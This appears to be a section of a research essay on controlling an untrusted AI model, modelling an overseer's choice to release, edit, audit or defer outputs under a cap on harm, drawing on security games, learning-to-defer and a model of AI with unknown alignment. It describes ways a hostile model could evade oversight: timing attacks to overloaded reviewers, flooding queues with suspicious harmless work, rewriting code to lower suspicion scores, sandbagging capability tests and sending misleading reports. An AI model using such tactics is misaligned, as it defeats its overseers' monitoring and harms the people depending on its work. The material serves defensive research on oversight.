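The idea of limiting the worst-case loss and then minimizing the expected loss comes from statistics. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed considering only procedures whose maximum risk is within a given amount of the lowest achievable maximum, then choosing the one with the lowest average risk under a prior distribution guessed from experience. An overseer's experience suggests that the model is nearly always honest, so the overseer minimizes the loss on honest work, and the cap limits the loss if that guess is wrong. Koenker and Gu (2026), in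 *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, use the same method to make estimates less sensitive to a badly chosen prior.

### An example with three bands

Suppose that honest outputs and the harm from attacks are as follows:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of honest outputs | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Harm from a released attack | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The harm rises with the score because the attacker has to do less damage to look innocent. A change that copies the whole customer database looks suspicious, while one that leaks a single record might pass for routine work.

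For a given V, the overseer can solve each band separately. It may let through at most a share V/H of the harm in a band. With a cap of 3, that is all of the harm in the low band, where an attack does only 2, half of it in the medium band and 30% in the high band. What remains is to find the cheapest way to let through a given share s:

- If s is at least one half, the overseer mixes release with editing and loses 0.2(1 − s) per honest output in the band.
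- If s is below one half, it mixes editing with deferral and loses 0.4 − 0.6s.

The best mix never combines release directly with deferral. Releasing half the outputs and deferring the rest would let through half the harm at a loss of 0.2, while editing all of them lets through the same amount of harm at a loss of 0.1.

At V = 3, the overseer therefore releases every low output and edits every medium one. In the high band it edits 60% of outputs and defers 40%, which lets through 60% × 5 = 3 units of harm on average. Honest work loses 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 of its value in the medium band and 0.05 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.011 in the high band. The total loss is 0.026, so honest work keeps 97.4% of its value.

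This policy fixes the editing threshold at the bottom of the medium band and randomizes the deferral threshold. For each output, the overseer sets the deferral threshold at the bottom of the high band with probability 0.4 and above every score with probability 0.6. The attacker may know these probabilities, but it must not know the threshold chosen for an output before submitting it. Without randomizing, the overseer would have to defer every high output to stay within the cap, and would lose 0.035.

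The thresholds depend on V and on how much harm editing removes. Editing starts where the harm from a released attack exceeds V, because always releasing would then break the cap. Deferral starts where that harm exceeds 2V, because always editing would then break the cap too. Neither threshold depends on how much value editing and deferral lose, provided that editing loses little enough to be worth using. In the benchmark with a fixed probability of harm, those losses did set the thresholds. Here they matter when the overseer chooses how low to set the cap.

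With more bands, deferral would increase gradually with the harm H that attacks do in each band. The overseer defers a share 1 − 2V/H of outputs where H is above 2V. At V = 3, it would defer 25% of outputs in a band where H is 8, 40% where H is 10 and 70% where H is 20.

### The frontier and its kinks

Repeating the calculation for other caps gives the Pareto frontier:

| Cap V | Low band | Medium band | High band | Loss |
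|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | release | release | release | 0 |
| 6 | release | release | edit 80%, release 20% | 0.004 |
| 5 | release | edit 33%, release 67% | edit | 0.010 |
| 3 | release | edit | edit 60%, defer 40% | 0.026 |
| 2 | release | edit 67%, defer 33% | edit 40%, defer 60% | 0.044 |
| 1 | edit | edit 33%, defer 67% | edit 20%, defer 80% | 0.142 |
| 0 | defer | defer | defer | 0.400 |

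Between neighbouring rows the frontier is a straight line, and its slope changes at each row. To see why, take the loss from lowering the cap by one unit in a single band:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By editing more outputs | 0.080 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| By deferring edited outputs | 0.240 | 0.015 | 0.003 |

In the high band, for example, editing an output removes 5 units of harm, so the overseer has to edit a further fifth of the band's outputs to lower the harm by one unit. The band holds 5% of honest work, and editing an honest output loses 0.1, so the extra editing loses 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001. Deferring an output that the overseer would otherwise edit removes another 5 units of harm but loses a further 0.3, so lowering the harm by one unit this way loses three times as much.

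The slope of the frontier is the sum of the figures for all the bands where the cap binds. From V = 10 down to 6, the cap binds only in the high band, and the slope is 0.001 per unit of V. At 6 the cap starts to bind in the medium band too, and the slope rises to 0.006. At 5 the overseer is editing every high output and has to start deferring some, so the slope rises to 0.008. At 3 the overseer is editing every medium output as well, and the slope rises to 0.018.

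Lowering the cap on the worst harm, V, loses value much faster below V = 2. The overseer then has to edit low-scoring outputs, which make up 80% of honest work, and each unit cut from V loses 9.8% of the value of honest work, up from 1.8%. At V = 1 the overseer has to start deferring these outputs, and the loss rises to 25.8% per unit. Cutting the worst harm from 10 to 2 therefore loses 4.4% of the value of honest work, while cutting it from 2 to 0 loses another 35.6%.

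Because the reductions in harm that require the least sacrifice always come first, the slope can only get steeper as the cap falls. V = 2 is therefore a natural place to stop in this example, though an overseer for whom 2 units of harm would be a catastrophe might still lower the cap further.

### The attacker's mix

At V = 3, an attack does 3 units of harm in the medium or high band and 2 in the low band, so the attacker has no reason to use the low band and is indifferent between the other two. The program still determines how the attacker divides its attacks between those two in equilibrium.

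The answer comes from *duality*. Every linear program is paired with another, called its dual, whose unknowns are weights on the limits in the original. Von Stengel recounts that when George Dantzig explained his early ideas about linear programming to John von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann gave him an "eye-popping" lecture on duality. Von Neumann had proved the basic theorem of zero-sum games in 1928 and suspected that linear programming and zero-sum games were the same subject. For a zero-sum game, one player's best strategy solves the linear program and the other player's solves the dual. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) sets out such a pair for games in which a defender guards targets and an attacker picks one to strike.

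The dual value of the cap in a band is the loss the overseer would avoid by allowing one more unit of harm in that band alone. Between V = 3 and V = 5, the overseer is deciding how many medium outputs to edit and how many high ones to defer, so the dual values are 0.005 in the medium band and 0.003 in the high band. The dual value in the low band is zero because the cap does not bind there. Dividing each dual value by their sum, 0.008, gives the attacker's mix, which is 5/8 of its attacks in the medium band and 3/8 in the high band.

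If one unit of harm is as bad as losing one honest output, the total of 0.008 means that both players are in balance at 8 attacks per 1,000 honest outputs. The medium band contains five of these attacks and 150 of the honest outputs, and the high band contains the other three attacks and 50 honest outputs. Editing the whole medium band would prevent 5 × 3 = 15 units of harm and lose 150 × 0.1 = 15 units of honest work. Deferring the whole high band instead of editing it would prevent 3 × 5 = 15 more units of harm and lose 50 × 0.3 = 15 more units of honest work. The overseer is therefore indifferent in both bands and willing to randomize.

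If the attacker instead made six of the eight attacks in the medium band and two in the high band, the overseer would gain by editing every medium output and would stop deferring high ones. The attacker would then do better by attacking in the high band. As in the classification game, the attacker keeps the ratio of attacks to honest outputs at the level where two responses are equally good under a fixed-probability rule.

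So the attacker makes most of its attacks in the medium band, even though a high-scoring attack can do more damage, because honest work is three times as common there and the overseer is more reluctant to respond. When the cap V is between 2 and 3, the attacker uses the medium band five times out of six. When V is between 1 and 2, it makes about 82% of its attacks in the low band, where any response disturbs most of the honest work.

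At the cap V = 3, where two segments of the frontier meet, any attacker mix that puts 5/8 to 5/6 of attacks in the medium band is consistent with the overseer's policy. The policy is unique at this cap, so the overseer can carry it out without knowing which mix the attacker uses.

### Choosing a cap or a weight

An overseer could also skip the cap and minimize the loss of honest work plus the harm from attacks, weighting the harm by a guess at how common attacks are. This method is closely related to using a cap. *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this link for airport security. For any weight on passengers' waiting time, there is a limit on risk such that minimizing the wait within that limit also gives the best policy for the weighted objective.

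In the example, if a unit of harm is again as bad as losing one honest output, the best cap depends on the attack rate as follows:

| Attacks per 1,000 honest outputs | Best cap V |
|---|---|
| below 1 | 10 |
| 1 to 6 | 6 |
| 6 to 8 | 5 |
| 8 to 18 | 3 |
| 18 to 98 | 2 |
| 98 to 258 | 1 |
| above 258 | 0 |

The boundaries are the slopes of the frontier, multiplied by 1,000. An overseer who believes the attack rate is between 2% and 9% of the honest rate does not need a better estimate, because V = 2 is best throughout that range. Weights also pick out only the caps where the frontier bends. At exactly 8 attacks per 1,000, every cap from 3 to 5 gives the same total, and at any other rate no cap strictly between 3 and 5 is best.

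The top row shows why a cap is preferable. If the overseer believes that fewer than one output in a thousand is an attack, minimizing the weighted total means releasing everything, and any attack does its full 10 units of harm. Shah and colleagues prefer a hard limit for a different reason, which is that a weight requires the security agency to put risk and delay, which are quite different, on one scale. Setting a cap also requires a judgement about how much harm the organization could tolerate, but that judgement does not depend on how often models turn out to be hostile.

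### Adding a scarce audit

The overseer can also use reviewers to audit outputs. An audit removes 80% of the harm and loses no honest work, but the reviewers have time for only 2% of outputs, which is close to 2% of honest outputs if attacks are rare. If z is the share of a band's outputs that the overseer audits, the cap in each band becomes H(1 − x/2 − y − 0.8z) ≤ V. The three shares may not exceed 1 in total, and the sum of hz over the bands may not exceed 0.02. This audit limit links the bands, because an audit used in one band is not available for another.

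At V = 3, the best policy uses every audit in the high band. Since that band holds 5% of honest outputs, the reviewers can read 40% of it. The overseer edits 44% and defers 16%. The harm that gets through is still 10 × (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.44 × 0.5) = 3. For 10,000 honest outputs, the change looks like this:

| | Without audits | With 200 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Medium outputs edited | 1,500 | 1,500 |
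| High outputs audited | 0 | 200 |
| High outputs edited | 300 | 220 |
| High outputs deferred | 200 | 80 |
| Value lost, in honest outputs | 260 | 204 |

The loss falls from 0.026 to 0.0204. An overseer that prefers more safety can instead keep the loss at 0.026 and lower the cap to about 2.7.

The 200 audits save the value of 56 honest outputs, or 0.28 of an output per audit. That 0.28 is the *shadow price* of audit capacity. Amaldi, in *Foundations of Operations Research*, defines a resource's shadow price as the most a company would pay for one more unit of it. An overseer with time for one more audit could save the value of another 0.28 of an honest output while staying within the cap.

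The figure comes from the mix of editing and deferral that an audit replaces. An audited output still carries 20% of its possible harm. Without the audit, the mix that lets through the same 20% in the high band with the smallest loss is to edit with probability 0.4 and defer with probability 0.6, which loses 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28. In the table, 200 audits replace 80 edits and 120 deferrals.

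In the medium band, an audit would save only 0.16 of value. The overseer is editing every output there, and an audit removes 30 percentage points more of the harm than an edit does. Replacing an edit with an audit therefore lets the overseer release another 0.6 of an output unedited. Each audit avoids 1.6 edits, and each edit loses 0.1 of value. An audit saves more value in the high band because it replaces deferrals, which lose four times as much value as edits.

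The shadow price holds only over a certain range. As capacity grows, the saving from each further audit changes in steps:

| Outputs audited, per 10,000 | Saving from one more audit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 333 | 0.28 |
| 333 to 1,375 | 0.16 |
| above 1,375 | 0 |

At 333 audits, the overseer no longer defers any high outputs, and further audits replace only edits. At 1,375 audits, it no longer edits anything either. It stays within the cap by auditing some medium and high outputs at random and releasing the rest. Beyond that point, more reviewers would save no honest work unless the overseer also lowered the cap, so a manager deciding whether to hire should not multiply 0.28 by the number of audits a new team could do.

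How much an audit saves also depends on the cap. When V is between 5 and 10, the overseer defers nothing, so the first audits save 0.16 each. At V = 0 they save nothing, because an audited output may still carry a fifth of its harm and only deferral removes all of it. If reviewers wrongly rejected enough good code to lose 0.05 of an output's value per audit, the saving in the high band would fall from 0.28 to 0.23, so audits would still be worth doing.

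### Threat screening at airports

Airport security poses the same problem of matching checks to risks. Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) worked with the US Transportation Security Administration and, in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, modeled the problem as a *threat screening game*. The screener divides passengers into categories by risk level and flight, then assigns each passenger to a team, which is a combination of checks such as an X-ray machine and a walk-through metal detector. Each team has its own chance of detecting each method of attack, and each machine can screen a limited number of passengers per hour. The screener commits to a randomized assignment. The attacker observes the probabilities, then chooses an hour, a flight and a method of attack.

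In oversight, outputs replace passengers, score bands replace categories, and the teams become the four responses, which stop none, half, 80% or all of the harm. Brown and colleagues also solve a linear program with a constraint for each choice open to the attacker. However, their screener minimizes the worst expected damage with a fixed capacity, while the overseer limits the worst expected damage and minimizes the loss of honest work. The formulation in Shah and colleagues is closer to the overseer's because it minimizes passengers' average wait under a hard limit on risk.

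Brown and colleagues compared three screeners on randomly generated games. One treated all passengers alike, one considered their risk level, and one considered both risk level and flight. The third did best at every number of flights. In one game with five flights, the less flexible screeners protected one flight well and left another exposed. The ranking was certain in advance because a screener can always ignore extra information, but the size of the gain depends on how much the targets differ. The gain is large in the three-band example, where an overseer who handled every output alike would have to edit 60% of outputs and defer 40% to keep harm within 3. This would lose 22% of the value of honest work, compared with 2.6% for the policy that uses the score.

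In the airport model, a terrorist can pick a flight but not a risk level, which the agency assigns from information such as flight history. The screener does not know which risk level the attacker has, so it finds the worst case for each level and weights it by the probability that the attacker has that level. An AI model also does not usually choose its tasks. If an engineer asks for a change to a help page, the model can decide what to hide in the change, but it cannot turn the job into work on the payment system. An overseer could therefore set a separate cap for each kind of request, as Shah and colleagues do for each risk level, and accept more lost work where the possible harm is greatest.

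An attacker can exploit the hours when reviewers are overloaded. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversary who arrives when the checkpoint is busy and many of the passengers are low-risk. Similarly, if traffic to the overseer doubles at noon, reviewers might check only half of the high-scoring outputs assigned to them. If the overseer releases the rest, a high-scoring attack does 10 × (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.5) = 4.6 units of harm instead of 3, and a patient attacker will wait for noon. If the overseer defers them instead, the harm falls to 2.6, but honest work is delayed or loses quality. A fixed audit budget therefore needs a safe fallback for outputs the reviewers never reach.

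### From shares to actual assignments

A linear program gives shares, such as 44% of high outputs, but the overseer has to choose a definite response to each output. When only one response is scarce, the overseer can always randomize over fixed assignments in a way that gives the right shares and never exceeds the audit limit. Xu shows that a defender with n targets needs at most n + 1 of these assignments. At V = 3 without audits, two are enough. Both edit the medium band, but one edits the high band and the other defers it.

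The best mix is harder to compute when responses share resources. Suppose there are three machines, each able to check one passenger an hour, and a thorough check needs two of them. Only one thorough check fits in any hour, because it leaves a single machine over, so no lottery can average more than one an hour. But a calculation that only limits each machine's average use would allow one and a half, by using each of the three possible pairs half the time. Brown and colleagues show that conflicts of this kind make the general screening problem NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

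An overseer would face the same conflict if its human reviewers also had to approve edits and the trusted model that writes replacements also had to prepare those edits. Rounding large numbers usually causes little error, since moving from 4.5 outputs to 5 is proportionally a much smaller change than moving from 0.5 to 1. In *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games*, Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues (2018) rounded the shares in simulated airport games and repaired any assignment that broke a limit. The screener's average loss never exceeded about 1.5%.

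### Reviewers who can check different things

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) drops the assumption used so far that any reviewer can read any output. Its model has several auditors, each able to investigate only some violations. A manager might audit only direct reports, and a privacy specialist might not be able to judge a financial record. These restrictions limit the total audit probability across a group of targets. For example, if only two auditors can examine a certain five targets, the audit probabilities of those five can add up to at most two.

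In Blocki and colleagues' model, the organization also chooses how harshly to punish, and harsher punishment hurts the organization too, for example by creating a fearful workplace. Choosing the punishment together with the audit probabilities makes the problem non-linear, because the attacker's expected punishment is the audit probability multiplied by the punishment. Blocki and colleagues therefore fix the punishment, solve the resulting linear program, and repeat this for many closely spaced punishment levels. Repeatedly halving the range of levels could miss the best one, because the result may rise, fall and rise again as the punishment increases.

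When some reviewers can judge only certain outputs, each kind of reviewer has its own shadow price, the loss avoided by one more of its audits. Suppose that security engineers, who can judge high-scoring code, do half of the 200 audits, and generalists, who can judge only medium-scoring code, do the other half. At V = 3, measured in units of one honest output's value, the security engineers save 100 × 0.28 = 28 and the generalists save 100 × 0.16 = 16. The loss is 216 per 10,000 outputs, compared with 204 if every reviewer could judge all the code. Training one generalist to judge high-scoring code would save a further 0.12 for each audit that person does, until the overseer has no high-scoring outputs left to defer.

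## When to hand the task to a trusted model

Deferral protects the overseer even from attacks nobody understands, because the trusted model starts from scratch and the untrusted model's flaws stay out of the product. This protection depends on the trusted model working independently. If it starts from the untrusted model's draft, or relies on that model's comments and test results, some of the harm may return.

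The calculations so far assume that deferral always loses 0.4 of an honest output's value, but the real loss varies a good deal. A weaker trusted model may rewrite a help page well but fail at a difficult change to the payment system. Deferral also delays the work, because the trusted model starts only after the overseer has rejected the first attempt. If a person takes the trusted model's place, the delay may be longer because other tasks are already waiting.

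An overseer can estimate how much capability is lost by deferring to the trusted model by giving both models the same test tasks, though the untrusted model might underperform on purpose. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) assume that an AI agent can hide a capability but cannot fake one. If that is true and the untrusted model can't cheat on the tests, they may underestimate the loss but will not overestimate it.

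### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives a classifier the same penalty every time it declines to answer. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out that someone still has to decide the declined case, and may decide it badly. In their example, a skin cancer detector that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment should pass those cases to a doctor only if the doctor is better at them, and should otherwise answer even though its confidence is low.

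Their method, *learning to defer*, trains the program to make the whole system accurate. Let s be 1 if the program passes a case on and 0 if it answers. Training minimizes the sum over all cases of

(1 − s) × (the program's loss) + s × (the decision-maker's loss).

If the decision-maker's loss is the same in every case, this method reduces to the older approach with a constant penalty. Otherwise, the program learns to defer the cases that the decision-maker handles better. In the simplest version, it defers the cases that fall between two cut-offs, as in Chow's rule.

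The overseer therefore needs a separate deferral threshold for each kind of task. Suppose half of all changes are routine and half are difficult, and that deferral loses 0.1 on routine work and 0.7 on difficult work, an average of 0.4. A harmful change still does 10 units of harm, and the overseer can only release or defer. It should then defer routine changes when the chance of harm is above 1% and difficult ones when it is above 7%. If the chance is 3% for both, the overseer defers the routine changes and releases the difficult ones.

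The attacker can't choose its tasks, but it can choose which of them to attack. If it leaves routine work alone and attacks difficult work twice as often, the chance of harm there rises to 6%, which is still below the threshold. The average loss per change is then:

| Policy | Attacks spread evenly | Attacks on difficult work only |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Defer routine work only | 0.20 | 0.35 |
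| Defer everything | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The learned rule is the best of the three when attacks stay where they were in the training data, but it does worse than releasing everything once the attacker adapts to the rule.

Learning to defer has this weakness because it treats bad outputs as unintentional errors. Madras and colleagues train on a fixed set of cases and treat the decision-maker as a black box that doesn't change. A program that misreads unpigmented melanomas will keep misreading them whatever the deferral rule, so past cases are a good guide to future ones. They note that real decision processes can be game-theoretic, but their model includes no player who gains from a wrong answer.

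Learning which trusted model is good at which tasks also takes data. When there are several to choose from, standard training runs every model on every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) queries at most one model per example, and only when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree enough. This matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries. It saves queries during training but does not reduce the number of tasks the finished rule defers.

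### Attacks on the decision to defer

*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attacker to this literature. It studies systems in which a program called a rejector sends each query to a main model or to one of several experts. The attacker makes small changes to the query so that the rejector sends it to the wrong place. The attack can be untargeted, aiming for any worse choice, or targeted, steering the query to a particular expert, perhaps because the attacker knows that expert is weak or shares in the fees it charges for each query.

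Their defence, called SARD, trains the rejector by looking for the small change to each query that would shift the rejector's scores the most, then penalizing the rejector for the size of that shift. Montreuil and colleagues compared SARD with an existing method on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 categories. They included one expert that could recognize only a few categories, and assumed the attacker knew this.

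| | No attack | Untargeted attack | Steered to the weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

The existing method lost more than three quarters of its accuracy under an untargeted attack, even though the attacker never altered the main model or the experts. SARD kept most of its accuracy under attack, but was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than the existing method without one. That difference was much smaller in the other tests. On an object-detection task, SARD scored 43.9 without an attack and 39.0 under an untargeted one, while the existing method fell from 44.4 to 9.7. On a house-price task, the two methods had the same error without an attack.

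*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to systems that learn to answer and to defer at the same time. In these systems, one altered query can spoil both the answer and the decision about who should give it. The paper's defence trains the system against a separate worst-case change for each possible outcome. A real attacker can make only one change to the query, so a system that does well against this stronger attack is also protected against the real one.

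These defences assume that the attacker can change the query only slightly, for example by shifting the colours of an image. An untrusted model that writes two hundred lines of code has no such limit. It can rewrite all of them to lower the suspicion score, as long as the code still does harm. The experiments still show that deferral rules are fragile, but the recovery under SARD may not carry over to code.

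### Deferring to people with a backlog

A trusted model that is software can run in many copies, so tasks sent to it rarely wait long, but people are harder to add. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, criticize learning to defer for giving each human decision a fixed cost, even though a team of experts can finish only so many cases an hour and each new case delays those behind it. The cost of deferral therefore rises and falls with the backlog.

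Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule for a language model backed by human experts. The system should defer an answer when the expected cost of an error is greater than the marginal cost of deferral, which includes the expert's time and the extra waiting that one more case causes. Suppose that a person finishes a waiting task in any given hour with probability one half, and that each waiting task loses 0.02 of an honest output's value per hour. By their formula, if no further tasks arrive, adding one to a queue of b tasks increases the total loss from waiting by 0.02 × (b + 1)/0.5. With the usual 0.4 for deferral itself and harm of 10, the threshold between release and deferral moves as follows:

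| Tasks already waiting | Loss from deferring one more | Defer if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 4.4% |
| 9 | 0.80 | 8% |
| 19 | 1.20 | 12% |

In tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference, but only once the experts fell behind.

Content moderation has the same problem. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's 60 billion posts a month and roughly 15,000 reviewers. Platforms typically remove posts above one harmfulness score, keep those below a lower score, and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed thresholds ignore the backlog of posts awaiting review, and that a post type's average harmfulness is a poor guide to which posts need a reviewer.

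To see why, suppose a platform has two types of post. Half the posts of the first type do 1 unit of harm and half do 1 unit of good. They average zero, so keeping them is no better or worse than removing them, and keeping them all lets through 0.5 units of harm per post. In the second type, 90% of posts do 2 units of good and 10% do 10 units of harm. They average 0.8 units of good, so the platform keeps them, but this lets through 1 unit of harm per post. A reviewer therefore prevents twice as much harm by reading the type that looks safer on average. An overseer could face the same choice with a kind of code change that is nearly always sound but occasionally disastrous.

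Their algorithm sends a post to review when the expected loss from leaving it to the AI exceeds a congestion measure based on the number of similar posts already waiting. The average loss from relying on the AI alone, or on people alone, can grow in proportion to how long posts stay up. Under their rule, it grows only with the square root of that time.

Deferral also affects what the overseer can learn, because in both models the system gets feedback on whether the AI was right only when a person handles the case. If its estimates for some range of scores are too confident, it stops deferring there and never collects the cases that would correct them. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming low accuracy at each confidence level until enough reviewed cases show otherwise. Lykouris and Weng reserve a place at the front of the review queue for the posts that would be most informative.

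Wang and Rachev add a model whose reliability changes over time. They prove that the best threshold rises with the backlog, as in the table, and falls when the model becomes less reliable. The experts therefore get more work when more of it is risky. Past a certain point, no policy can meet the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely. For example, if 100 changes arrive each hour and safety requires deferring 12 of them, but the experts can finish only 10, the backlog grows by two an hour.

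They list adversarial activity among the possible causes of lower reliability, but in their model reliability changes at random and does not respond to the threshold. Instead of waiting for a busy hour, an attacker can lengthen the queue by submitting harmless work that looks suspicious. A threshold that rises with the backlog would then let the attack through. An overseer who has capped the expected harm cannot raise the threshold past the point where that cap is reached, and so must delay or reject work when the queue is full.

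### An AI whose alignment is unknown

The research on queues covers when a person would do better than an AI that makes mistakes. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) is about when to rely on an AI that may be trying to do harm. In its model, a "designer" chooses which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group would benefit (the base rate), but not which patients.

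An AI can use further data, such as scans or genetic markers, to pick out individual patients for treatment. It is either fully aligned and maximizes the designer's payoff, or fully misaligned and minimizes that payoff. The designer can't tell which, and doesn't know how the data relate to the benefit of treatment. The designer can fix the share of each group that receives treatment, which is easy to verify afterwards, and can restrict the AI's data.

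Each policy has a best-case payoff, where the AI is aligned and the data are as helpful as they could be, and a worst-case payoff, where the AI is misaligned and the data give it the most scope for harm. The designer maximizes a weighted average of the two, with weight η on the worst case.

At the *distrust point*, the designer ignores the AI. They treat everyone in the group if the base rate is at least one half and nobody if it is lower, so the best and worst cases are the same. At the *reliance point*, the designer gives the AI the most useful amount of discretion. With unrestricted data, this means setting the treatment rate equal to the base rate and letting the AI choose the patients.

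### Why the trade-off is one for one

Suppose a group has a base rate of 4/9, meaning that 4/9 of its patients benefit from treatment. At the distrust point, the designer treats nobody and the payoff is 0. If the designer lets the AI treat 4/9 of the group, an aligned AI picks exactly the patients who benefit, and the payoff is 4/9. A misaligned AI picks only patients who do not benefit, which it can do because they make up 5/9 of the group, and the payoff is −4/9.

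Every patient that the designer lets the AI choose therefore adds 1 to the best case and takes 1 from the worst. If we plot the best case against the worst, the policies on the frontier form a straight line with a slope of −1. The possible gain and loss are also equal for a group with a base rate of 70%, where the distrust point is to treat everyone, for a payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the AI may exclude 30% of patients, an aligned AI excludes those who would not benefit, which raises the payoff by 0.3 to 0.7. A misaligned AI excludes patients who would benefit, which lowers the payoff by 0.3 to 0.1.

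With a slope of −1, the choice depends only on whether η is above or below one half. Fudenberg and Liang work through the case where η is 5/8. Relying on the AI for the 4/9 group then gives

5/8 × (−4/9) + 3/8 × 4/9 = −1/9,

which is worse than the 0 from shutting the AI out. A lower treatment rate reduces both the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so the total stays negative. They conclude that limits on treatment rates reduce the designer's exposure to the AI without making each unit of benefit any safer.

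The fixed rate still matters because the worst case is worse without it. In the 2025 version of *Friend or Foe*, the AI reports how the data predict benefit, and the designer treats everyone whose reported chance of benefiting is at least one half. In a population where 40% would benefit, a misaligned AI could report a chance of two thirds for the 60% who would not, and zero for everyone else. These reports average to the known 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie and treats exactly the 60% who would not benefit, for a payoff of −0.6. If the designer had fixed the treatment rate at 40%, the worst payoff would have been −0.4.

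### Restricting what the AI can learn

The designer can do better than a slope of −1 by limiting what the data reveal, for example by removing variables or making them coarser. Suppose that every patient in the 4/9 group has at least a one-in-three chance of benefit, whatever the data show. The data may still identify patients who are certain to benefit.

In the best case, 1/6 of the group are certain to benefit and the other 5/6 have a one-in-three chance, which averages 4/9. The designer sets the treatment rate at 1/6. An aligned AI treats the certain cases, for a payoff of 1/6. A misaligned AI treats patients with a one-in-three chance, so a third of them benefit, two thirds do not, and the payoff is 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18. The best case is now three times as large as the worst, and the weighted payoff is

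5/8 × (−1/18) + 3/8 × 1/6 = 1/36.

This is above zero, so the designer should now rely on the AI. Other values for the lowest chance give less:

| Lowest chance of benefit | Treatment rate | Best case | Worst case | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% | 0.444 | −0.444 | −0.111 |
| 1/4 | 25.9% | 0.259 | −0.130 | 0.016 |
| 1/3 | 16.7% | 0.167 | −0.056 | 0.028 |
| 2/5 | 7.4% | 0.074 | −0.015 | 0.019 |
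| 4/9 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the lowest chance equals the base rate, the data carry no information, so the AI can't contribute anything. The designer should restrict data in only one direction. If it would otherwise treat nobody, it should allow data that identify patients who will clearly benefit and limit data that identify patients who will not, because only a misaligned AI would use the latter to decide whom to treat. If it would otherwise treat everyone, the reverse holds.

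### Which groups to rely on first

Fudenberg and Liang extend the example to three age groups. Patients aged 18 to 39 keep the earlier base rate of 4/9, those aged 40 to 75 have a base rate of 7/10, and those over 75 have a base rate of 1/10. The designer should rely on the AI first in the group whose base rate is closest to one half, because the default decision is least certain there. As the weight on the worst case rises, the designer should stop relying on the AI in the opposite order.

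| Age group | Base rate | Distance from 1/2 | Rely on the AI if η is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 39 | 4/9 | 1/18 | 0.90 |
| 40 to 75 | 7/10 | 1/5 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 2/5 | 0.56 |

The cutoffs come from comparing what the designer can gain and lose on each patient. The designer gains 1 when an aligned AI goes against the default for the right patient. A misaligned AI goes against it for the wrong patient, but restricting its data can prevent it from finding anyone much worse than average. Treating an average patient aged 18 to 39 loses 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9, so relying on the AI can benefit the designer if 1 − η > η/9, or η < 0.9. Treating an average patient over 75 loses 0.8, so the cutoff falls to 1/1.8, or about 0.56. Close to a cutoff, the designer lets the AI change the decision for very few patients.

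Adding up the groups produces a frontier made of straight segments. Suppose the three groups are equally large. The designer keeps the one-in-three minimum for the youngest group, limits the highest chance of benefit in the middle group to 3/4, and leaves the data for the oldest group unrestricted. The payoffs per patient are then:

| Groups where the AI chooses | Worst case | Best case | Best-case gain per unit of worst-case loss |
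|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.133 | 0.133 | |
| 18 to 39 | 0.115 | 0.189 | 3 |
| 18 to 39, and 40 to 75 | 0.104 | 0.211 | 2 |
| all three | 0.070 | 0.244 | 1 |

The frontier bends at each row, as the frontier of audits, edits and deferrals did, because the designer takes the most favourable trades first. If no group had restricted data, every trade would be one for one and the bends would disappear. A designer who can also choose new restrictions for each value of η does better, and the full frontier is the outer edge of all these bent lines.

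### Reading distrust as deferral

Treating Fudenberg and Liang's distrust point as deferral to a trusted model is an interpretation, since they do not discuss deferral. The paper offers some support for it by comparing withholding the extra data from the AI with leaving the decision to a human. Distrust also shares the main property of deferral, which is that the payoff is the same whether or not the AI is hostile. If the groups are kinds of request, the overseer can use the cutoff rule to decide which kinds to give to the trusted model from the start.

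The interpretation fits badly in one important respect, because the designer has no suspicion score. The designer sets its policy before the AI acts and never inspects an individual choice, so the cutoff applies to a group's base rate and cannot identify which outputs to discard. An overseer without a score would be in a similar position. Deferring a random 10% of outputs would lower the expected harm of an attack from 10 to 9 and lose 4% of the value of honest work, and each further 10% would have the same effect. A useful score improves on this fixed tradeoff by showing where deferral prevents more harm, much as restricted data do for the designer.

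A fixed treatment rate also has no close equivalent when an AI writes code, because one harmful code change can do almost any amount of damage. A fixed rate would suit an AI that chooses from a list, such as which of 1,000 security alerts to dismiss, because the overseer can limit how many it dismisses. Distrust is also immediate and uses no scarce labour, while a trusted model can be slow or busy.

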